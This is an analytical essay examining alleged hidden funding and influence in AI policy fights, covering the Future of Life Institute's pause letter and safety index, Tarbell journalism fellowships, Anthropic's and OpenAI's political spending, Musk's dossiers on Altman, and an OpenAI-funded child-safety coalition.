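People arguing about the letter often confuse Musk's reasons for signing it with the institute's reasons for writing it. Musk may well have seen an advantage for xAI, but that is little evidence about the motives of the institute, which had been funding AI safety research for eight years, or of the other signatories, who numbered more than 1,800 by the end of the week. The only direct evidence about who drafted the letter is the institute's own account, and the institute is an interested party. Nobody has published a draft or message that contradicts that account.

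Musk's signature drew criticism from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose research the letter cited. She thought it "pretty rich" of him to sign a warning about propaganda and untruth after reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter under his ownership. She and three other cited researchers objected to the letter, mostly because they thought it neglected harms that AI was already causing. Musk's funding of the institute has no bearing on whether that objection is right.

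### How the institute's index grades xAI

Twice a year, the institute publishes grades for the safety practices of leading AI companies. If it were secretly working for Musk, one might expect it to grade xAI leniently.

The fourth and newest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. The institute's staff chose nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. They gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the results with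 those of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
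| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It failed outright on current harms, on governance and on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people. The institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company and found no procedure linking the danger thresholds in its safety framework to decisions about releasing models. OpenAI came second and led on risk assessment.

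Part of xAI's poor showing has to do with its dealings with the institute. xAI did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so it was partly grading companies on whether they agreed with the institute. But these are two of the ten indicators in a single area, where xAI got a D, better than the Fs it got in three other areas.

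These grades are decent evidence that the institute is not protecting Musk now. A front would have little reason to publish a failing grade for its backer's company while placing his main enemy second. It could do so for cover, but the grade would hurt the company, since journalists and legislators read the index. The 2026 grades are weaker evidence about the past. They can't establish who influenced a letter written three years earlier, because Musk may have lost interest in the institute, or fallen out with it, after 2023.

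The grades also came from a panel of reviewers, not from the institute. The institute had plenty of influence because it chose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence, but an honest panel could have failed xAI even if the institute's staff had wanted the company to pass.

A good grade for xAI would not have proved that the institute favoured a donor, either. In December 2025 xAI ranked just above Z.ai and Meta, with a lead of 0.07 points over Meta, and a suspicious reader could have taken that for a favour to an old donor. A grade much better than the evidence supports would count against the institute, and readers can check for one because the institute publishes the evidence that its reviewers saw.

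OpenAI has more cause than xAI to complain about the panel. The seven reviewers included Sneha Revanur, and OpenAI had subpoenaed her organisation, Encode. They also included Russell, who had advised the institute, helped with the pause letter and signed the petition for AB 501. The institute says it selected reviewers partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest", which is hard to reconcile with Revanur's inclusion. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot see how Revanur or Russell marked OpenAI. If anyone did try to punish the company, the effect was small. Its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to turn a C+ into a C.

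The index's results also do not rule out a bias towards Anthropic. The company came first in both editions, and Jaan Tallinn, a director of the institute and a past donor to it, has invested in the company. However, Anthropic never scored above a C+, and the reviewers criticised it for weakening its promise to pause development and for "questionable military engagements".

### The Tarbell fellowships

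In October 2025, NBC News reported on OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits. OpenAI complained privately to the newsroom that autumn that an outside organisation had paid the reporter. Tani (2025) first reported the complaint in December, in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, for the news site Semafor.

The organisation was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which launched in 2022. It pays reporters, most of them early in their careers, to cover AI in established newsrooms for several months. Time has hosted four of its fellows, and Bloomberg, The Verge, The Information and the Los Angeles Times have also taken part. The centre's backers include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation that manages the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

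An organisation that OpenAI had subpoenaed was helping to fund the fellowship of a reporter who wrote about the subpoenas. OpenAI was right that readers should have known. NBC added a note about the connection to the article only after the complaint and, by Tani's account, "quietly", so people who had already read the article probably never saw the note.

People at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the fellows answer to newsroom editors, not to Tarbell, but none would discuss the arrangement on the record. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the centre kept a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never assigned stories or suggested angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving, whose spokesperson Naina Bajekal used to be executive editor of Time, also said it had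 no say in coverage.

These answers address the risk that a funder might order or soften a story, but they do less to address a funder's influence on which subjects get covered. A foundation that pays for more AI reporters will get more stories about AI companies, including unflattering ones, even if it never contacts an editor. Tarbell says openly that it wants to hold those companies to account. Supporters of AI companies told Tani that newsrooms were accepting free labour and tilting their coverage towards one ideology in return.

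Tani found that the fellows' output was more varied than that. Some of their stories were positive about AI, and others criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. NBC's reporting on the subpoenas also included a defence of OpenAI's motives by the litigator Ray Seilie. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the article, not by the reporting. The company declined to comment to Semafor.

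Musk had little to do with the NBC article. His only link to it is two old gifts to the institute, which now gets almost all its money from other sources. The institute was one of several funders of a centre connected to the article, and the article still had to get past NBC's editors. OpenAI's complaint was about the institute's own interest in the story, which was real and would have been the same without Musk's gifts.

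Tani thought editors "may want to think twice" about taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view, especially when public trust in the media is low. Semafor itself had hosted a Tarbell fellow that year but ended the arrangement after a few weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined Tani's request for an opinion, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

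## Anthropic, its investors and the groups that favour regulation

On 14 October 2025, four days after Jason Kwon published OpenAI's subpoena to Encode, David Sacks blamed AI laws on a different rival developer, Anthropic. Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

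Regulatory capture normally means that an agency serves the industry it regulates. Sacks used the term to mean that a company was lobbying for rules because its competitors would find them harder to follow. He did not accuse Anthropic of secretly paying anyone. But if he was right, a group like Encode, which had sponsored SB 53 in California, was at best doing unpaid lobbying for a rich company.

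Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also replied that month. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

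Anthropic helped the cause of state regulation, but Sacks exaggerated its part by calling it "principally responsible". Earlier in 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the ban, but so did many other organisations, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. No AI company could have produced that margin by itself. California's legislature had also passed SB 1047, the earlier safety bill, in 2024.

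### What Anthropic stood to gain

Regulation can protect big companies from small ones because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Anthropic had revenue running at $7 billion a year in October 2025 and could easily pay people to write safety documents, while a startup with twelve employees would struggle to do so. The $500 million threshold in SB 53 removes most of that advantage, at least until a startup grows past it. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. So the company did help shape the bill, as Sacks suspected, but in a way that reduced the burden on startups.

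The law could still have cost Anthropic's large rivals more than it cost Anthropic, which already had a written safety policy. The difference was probably small for OpenAI, which had signed the European Union's code of practice and wanted California to accept that instead.

Some of Anthropic's other requests fit the charge better. When Anthropic (2026) explained a political donation in July 2026, it also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against "distillation attacks". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which lets a competitor cheaply copy some of the stronger model's abilities. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had told the US Senate that the Chinese company Alibaba did this to its models on a record scale. Amodei also wanted mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models. He denied ever aiming to protect AI companies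 from competition.

Whatever Amodei's aim, Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors if they got fewer chips and did less copying. Both policies also have a national security case, and Amodei could cite senators, such as Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who worry about China getting the chips. A company can both gain from a policy and believe in it, and an outsider can't tell from the gain alone which mattered more. These proposals also differ from what Sacks complained about, which was state laws that he thought hurt American startups.

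Sacks also had a financial interest, because startup investors generally do better under light regulation. That is a reason to check his claims, just as Anthropic's revenue is only a reason to check Anthropic's claims.

### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Another version of the suspicion concerns the people who fund AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, led a $124 million funding round in Anthropic in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). Both men are major donors to AI safety groups, and their shares could rise in value if those groups won laws that favoured Anthropic.

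Tallinn has said online that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it, but says Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. He also says that how much he gives depends on how much he is worth. This policy answers the charge of greed better than the charge of bias. Spending the profits on safety groups means that he does not keep them, but those groups have more money when Anthropic does well.

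Moskovitz donates mainly through Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a compilation that is not very reliable, reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved $500 million of their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. If they did, they can no longer profit personally from that part of the stake, although its value still affects how much the nonprofit can give away.

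Coefficient Giving also has a family connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who founded it with Moskovitz and Tuna, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He was also on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported. Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded work on AI risk before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, was another large investor in Anthropic, through the $500 million FTX put into the company. That connection ended in 2024, when FTX's stake was sold to repay customers.

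OpenAI has complained about the Future of Life Institute, which has received money from Tallinn, and the Tarbell Center, which has received money from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI has published no evidence for its suspicion that Moskovitz secretly funded CANI.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has almost the opposite complaint. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Elmore is not a neutral witness, since the funder turned her group down, and funders reject applicants for many reasons. But her complaint suggests how funders could influence a field without telling anyone what to say. If groups trying to halt AI development cannot find large donors, while groups asking for safety reports can, then after a few years most of the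 surviving groups will want roughly what Anthropic wants. All of them may be sincere, and searching their messages for instructions would not reveal this influence.

Donations from Anthropic's own staff could make this problem much larger. The seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, which Transformer put at about $37.8 billion in early 2026. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever given away. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

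Some of those nonprofits have prepared for this. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from developers' employees. Transformer also has a stake in this subject. It discloses that Tarbell publishes it and that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

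### Encode's donors

Little is established about who pays for Encode, beyond the weakly sourced report that the Future of Life Institute has given it money.

If that is correct, Anthropic is connected to Encode only indirectly. Tallinn invested in Anthropic and helps to govern an institute that gave Encode money, but the institute apparently runs on Vitalik Buterin's gift and refuses donations from Anthropic. Such a grant would not make Anthropic a backer of Encode in any ordinary sense.

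However, one reported grant doesn't show who Encode's other donors are, and they might include people who own Anthropic shares. Kwon's complaint that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding applies to possible links with Anthropic as much as to links with Musk. Encode could address both suspicions by publishing the names of its larger donors and the amounts they gave, though some might then stop giving.

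### Leading the Future and Public First

In the 2026 congressional elections, people and companies with rival interests in AI openly funded political groups. Two networks did much of the spending. Both rely on super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but each network also includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

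| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards on AI developers |
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($40 million, barred from use in elections); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
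| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |

Andreessen and Horowitz run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. In its first FEC filing, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million between August and December 2025. It raised another $25 million in the next three months, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) gives a similar total, $75.5 million, and shows that nearly all of it came from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. By the end of March the committee had spent $24.4 million, including $10 million each to Think Big and American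 Mission.

That leaves a gap of roughly $65 million between what the network said it had raised and what its main committee had reported. Some of the difference may be pledges or money raised in April, and some may have gone to Build American AI. Citation Needed, a publication by the writer Molly White, notes that passing money through several committees and a nonprofit makes its original source harder to see.

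Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It listed the policies it expected the group to support, including transparency rules, chip controls, and opposition to overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

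Such a restriction has a limited effect on a group with other income, because if Anthropic pays for staff and public education, Public First can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Amodei's personal $1 million and gifts from Anthropic researchers went to the network's super PACs, which exist to influence elections. In April Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, to which employees can each give up to $5,000 a year for candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

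Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said it had raised over $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given $20 million. If the group's figure is accurate, at least three-quarters of the money had come from other donors, so describing the network as controlled by Anthropic would ignore most of its reported funding. Public First Action does not have to name these donors, who could include another developer or its investors.

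The networks spent the most on the race of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined figure of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's target lost but the nomination did not go to an opponent of AI regulation.

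AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, by the count that Stan cites. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $72.3 million, of which committees favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million and those favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The second figure includes groups outside Public First, such as Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from teachers' unions and AI industry employees. By this count, the side that wanted more regulation outspent its opponents in these races, although it often describes itself as an answer to the industry's wealth.

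Voters who saw the advertisements could not easily have guessed who had paid for them or why. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. An ad by Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another ad from the same network, Leading the Future, promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Anyone could look up the network's main donors, but the committees' names and these messages gave viewers little reason to think of AI companies.

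Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina on which its committees reportedly spent $4.8 million. It finished with just over $20 million left. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. The Democrats it backed won, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, and many of those candidates might have won without its help.

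Anthropic's gifts and the Brockmans' both count as disclosed funding on the scale of connections. Both networks also have donors the public cannot identify, but that alone doesn't make either one a front.

### Telling an ally from a front

Anthropic and Encode both supported SB 53, but this is very weak evidence about their motives, because a front for Anthropic and a youth-led safety group with no contact with the company would both have supported the bill. SB 53 also applies to Anthropic, which is only mild evidence against the capture theory, since the law may have burdened its rivals more.

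Issues on which a group's stated purpose conflicts with the interests of its supposed backer are more informative. A group that only agrees with Anthropic can be expected to criticise the company whenever the group's purpose calls for it. A funded ally might keep quiet then, while being open about the money and pursuing its own goals on other issues. A front would follow the company even when that meant abandoning its stated purpose, and would hide the reason.

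Encode has made at least one argument that is awkward for Anthropic. In its brief in Musk's case, Encode stressed how little the directors of a public benefit corporation legally owe the public. Anthropic is such a corporation, and Amodei cites this status when explaining why the company engages with policymakers. This is only mild evidence that Encode is independent of Anthropic, because the brief was directed at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and the ruling Encode wanted would have hurt OpenAI far more than an abstract point about corporate law hurt Anthropic.

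The Future of Life Institute is a better test of whether such groups work for Anthropic. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which could halt the most ambitious part of Anthropic's business and cost Tallinn, one of the institute's directors, a great deal of money. The institute also published criticisms of Anthropic by the reviewers of its index. An organisation working for the company would have had little reason to do either.

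Some supporters of regulation attack both camps. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI developers, executives and investors, and treats money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's circle as parts of the same problem. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, whose co-president had condemned OpenAI's subpoenas, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic", which would include Anthropic's. Critics like these make it hard to believe that the demand for regulation is mainly Anthropic's work.

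Anthropic does not support every restriction on AI. It opposed Alexander Oldham's ballot measures in California, although OpenAI had cited his stepsister's job at Anthropic as a reason for suspicion.

Public First Action fits the description of a funded ally. Anthropic announced its gifts and the policies it hoped to advance, and the network then backed candidates who favoured stronger safeguards. A good test of the group's independence would be a bill that its other donors wanted and Anthropic opposed. Such a bill might have to be very strict, because by July 2026 Anthropic was already asking for governments to have the power to slow or block the release of dangerous models.

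## Attacks and campaigns that a developer did pay for

Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, but two other cases, which became public in April 2026, were less open. In one, people connected to Elon Musk passed around damaging material about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk had paid at least one of them. In the other, OpenAI funded a child-safety coalition without some of its members knowing.

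### The research on Sam Altman

On 6 April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than a hundred interviews. Much of the article was about whether Altman tells the truth, but it also covered his rivals' actions against him. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* reproduces the main passage, which reports that "intermediaries directly connected to, and in at least one case compensated by, Musk" had circulated dozens of pages of opposition research. The pages listed shell companies associated with Altman and contact details for people close to him, and drew on interviews about his private life. One intermediary claimed that someone was tracking Altman's flights and the parties he attended.

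Farrow said in an interview for the magazine's radio programme, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that he and Marantz "have dossiers" from Musk's intermediaries, "in some cases paid by Elon Musk". The two reporters had no obvious wish to protect Altman, which makes their finding about Musk more credible. Their article set out accusations by Altman's former colleagues that he habitually lied to them.

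The passage does not name the person Musk paid or specify what the payment was for. Lia Russell went a little further in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, summarising the article as reporting that Musk had hired investigators to compile the research. Farrow was more careful in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, where he said that Musk and his associates were "seemingly" pushing the dossiers. It is hard to believe that people around Musk put together dozens of pages of surveillance without his knowledge, but nobody has published an instruction from him.

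Musk declined to be interviewed. Some of his intermediaries dealt with the magazine's fact-checkers. Farrow said that Musk had responses to parts of the article, but Farrow did not describe them. Musk's spokespeople did not immediately respond to the Sacramento Bee, Russell's newspaper.

Farrow spent months examining the personal allegations about Altman and could not corroborate them. He told The Verge that the dossiers "kind of amount to nothing" once you look at the underlying claims, and regretted that they distracted people from better-supported criticism.

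He also said that close to a dozen people called him about the rumours, including government officials, people at investment firms and rivals of Altman, and that he heard prominent executives repeat them at conferences as common knowledge. Most of these people presumably had no deal with Musk and were passing on what they had heard. People can repeat a claim that a rival has paid to spread without having any contact with the rival, though OpenAI's lawyers had treated it as suspicious when critics' arguments "echoed" Musk's.

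### Musk's messages to Mark Zuckerberg

OpenAI already had evidence of another private effort by Musk, who had approached Mark Zuckerberg about the 2025 bid. The messages between the two men became public in March 2026, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*.

Zuckerberg began the exchange on 3 February 2025, a week before the bid. He congratulated Musk on the progress of DOGE, the federal cost-cutting office Musk was then running, and offered to help. He wrote that Meta's teams were on alert to take down posts that threatened DOGE's staff or revealed their private details. Musk reacted with a heart, then asked whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP [intellectual property] with me and some others". Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk suggested a call the next day.

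According to court filings from August 2025, neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made an offer. The messages show that Musk tried to recruit one of OpenAI's largest competitors and that Zuckerberg was willing to hear more. If they spoke by phone, the conversation is not public.

Musk's lawyers tried to keep the messages out of the trial, calling his communications with prominent people "tangential and prejudicial". In the same filing, they said OpenAI wanted to show the jury several private exchanges in which the two men discussed Musk's political activity and his lawsuit. So the two men discussed the lawsuit as well as the bid, but a rival can discuss a lawsuit, and even hope it succeeds, without paying for it or shaping it.

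### OpenAI's letter to two attorneys general

On the day the New Yorker article appeared, Jason Kwon used it in a letter to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates. Jury selection in Musk's lawsuit was three weeks away. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) shows that the letter was in the news by that afternoon, California time.

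Kwon's account of Musk's attempts to gain control of OpenAI was largely accurate. Musk had proposed merging it with Tesla, had bid for the nonprofit's assets and was suing over the restructuring. Kwon's view that Musk acted for personal gain is a plausible interpretation.

Kwon went further than his evidence about the dossiers. He wrote that, according to that day's reporting, Musk was "directing the circulation of false and wholly unfounded allegations in the press". Farrow and Marantz had found nothing to support the personal allegations. But the passage about Musk reported connections and at least one payment, not that he directed the circulation.

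The claim about Zuckerberg has the least support. By Russell's account, Kwon accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding while Musk looked for incriminating information about Altman. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told her it was a coordinated effort by "two of the wealthiest, most powerful people in the world". One piece of evidence is a set of messages from February 2025 about a bid that Zuckerberg did not join, with no mention of research on Altman. The other is dossiers from people around Musk, which the New Yorker describes in a passage that does not mention Zuckerberg.

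Kwon also warned the two officials that Musk would use the trial to attack their own negotiations with OpenAI, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI presses for investigation of Musk ‘anti-competitive behavior’ ahead of trial*, a repost of a report in The Hill. Those negotiations had set the final terms of the restructuring in October 2025. Kwon described Musk's side as competitors who "spurn any responsibility for safety".

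Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter and declined to comment further. Russell's article gives no response from Jennings. OpenAI has kept making the accusation since the trial. On its web page *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, it cites evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg coordinated "in repeated attempts to undermine OpenAI's mission", but the released messages document only one proposal.

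In April 2026, Kwon had better evidence of covert work for Musk than he did when OpenAI sent its subpoenas in 2025, but press accounts of his letter do not mention any of the seven nonprofits.

### The ballot measure that OpenAI backed openly

In the same months, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, were campaigning together in California on children's use of chatbots. They had previously been opponents. In 2025 Common Sense Media co-sponsored a bill to restrict chatbots for young people. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then filed competing ballot measures.

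On 9 January 2026 they announced they were combining the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the new text, said it would require companies to use technology to estimate or check users' ages, give parents control over their children's use, and stop advertising aimed at children. Companies would also have to prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said that "in an ideal world" the legislature would quickly pass similar rules and save the measure's backers the cost of a ballot campaign (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026).

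Other advocates thought OpenAI had protected itself. In a February letter to four legislators, Common Cause (2026) and other groups argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from California's existing consumer protections. A critic told LAist that once voters had approved the rules, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change them, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, objecting that it limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families were suing OpenAI at the time over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

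OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the measure treated lawsuits. But its critics could point this out, and voters could have too, because OpenAI had put its name on the proposal from the first day.

The sponsors shelved the measure and turned to the legislature after Common Sense Media met some of the opponents in February. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), Steyer praised a proposal by Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla. In August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a child-safety bill by the same three legislators. OpenAI said the bill built on safety measures the company had long supported.

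### The coalition whose members had not heard of its funder

The move to the legislature also led to the case that looks most like a front. On 1 April 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had been recruiting child-safety organisations without making clear that OpenAI funded it. Other outlets repeated the story in stronger terms. Wilkins called the coalition "a front group" in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.

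These later articles mostly retell the Standard's reporting, so their number adds little to the evidence. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form it filed with the state, is a better check because it gives the coalition's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer who had accused the company's critics of dodging questions about who funded them, signed the form under penalty of perjury on 22 January.

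The form confirms that OpenAI backed the coalition, but not the Standard's report that it was the only donor. It also shows that the backing was public more than two months before the Standard's story. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* therefore went too far in describing the funding as secret.

The coalition was much less open with the organisations it approached. The most detailed retelling is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026). Zukas writes for Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and has its own interest in debates about online age checks, but the details come from the Standard.

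Three OpenAI lawyers set up the committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement with Common Sense Media. In February the committee emailed child-safety groups, describing the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. By March the committee was asking groups to endorse a set of policy principles instead, and the small print naming OpenAI was gone. The disclosure rule may have applied only to material about the ballot measure, which could explain the omission. The coalition's homepage and its page about members did not mention OpenAI either.

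The coalition launched on 17 March with fourteen member organisations. Two resigned after learning about OpenAI's role, and a third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called. One anonymous nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not call them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role before joining and declined. He told the Standard that he did not want OpenAI to "write their own rules for how they interact with children". The emails also named Assembly members as collaborators, but their offices said they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

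The main claim therefore holds up for at least three of the fourteen members, who had not known. The published accounts do not establish what the other eleven knew. The headline on Wilkins's article is also wrong to say that OpenAI had been funding the nonprofits' own work. The nonprofits had lent the coalition their names, and his article does not report that they received any money.

OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment. It could fairly answer a charge of total secrecy by pointing to the state filing and its public partnership with Common Sense Media, but that is a weak answer to the members who resigned. A small charity that receives an email about protecting children is likely to read it and perhaps look at the website, but unlikely to search state campaign records for the sender's full legal name.

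Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the website and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing", which means making a company's campaign look like a movement of ordinary people. The coalition also comes close to meeting the definition of a front. OpenAI paid for it and OpenAI's lawyers founded it. Its recruiters disclosed neither fact, although both were in state records.

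Zukas and Gizmodo also raise a possible personal motive for Altman. He chairs World, which sells identity checks and could gain customers from rules requiring age verification. Neither article shows that this influenced the campaign, and Common Sense Media wanted age checks though it had no stake in World.

### How the subpoenaed nonprofits compare

The evidence of payment, direction and concealment differs a good deal between these cases and the seven nonprofits.

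| Case | Payment | Direction | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on Altman | Musk paid at least one intermediary | Likely, but nobody has published an instruction | Hidden until reporters wrote about it |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | OpenAI pledged $10 million | OpenAI and Common Sense Media, jointly | None |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI, reportedly all of it | OpenAI's lawyers founded it | Named in state records, left off the website and out of the text of emails |
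| Seven subpoenaed nonprofits | Two old gifts from Musk to the Future of Life Institute; none known to the others | No evidence | Some donors unnamed, but no evidence that a rival is among them |

The two hidden efforts came to light without a subpoena. The people circulating the dossiers had to show them to someone, and copies reached reporters. The coalition had to email strangers, and some of them talked to the Standard, which published its story fifteen days after the launch. The seven nonprofits also dealt with many outsiders, including volunteers, legislators and former OpenAI employees, but none of these people is known to have revealed a message or payment that ties the groups' opposition to Musk. This is only moderate evidence in the nonprofits' favour, because a donor and a director can keep a gift secret more easily than people can hide a dossier they need others to read.

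### What one hidden campaign reveals about another

OpenAI was right that Musk's campaign against it went beyond what he did in public. The dossiers make it only a little more likely that he also funded one of the nonprofits, because he might well have paid for research on Altman even if he funded none of them. He was suing OpenAI, had tried to buy it, and could easily afford investigators.

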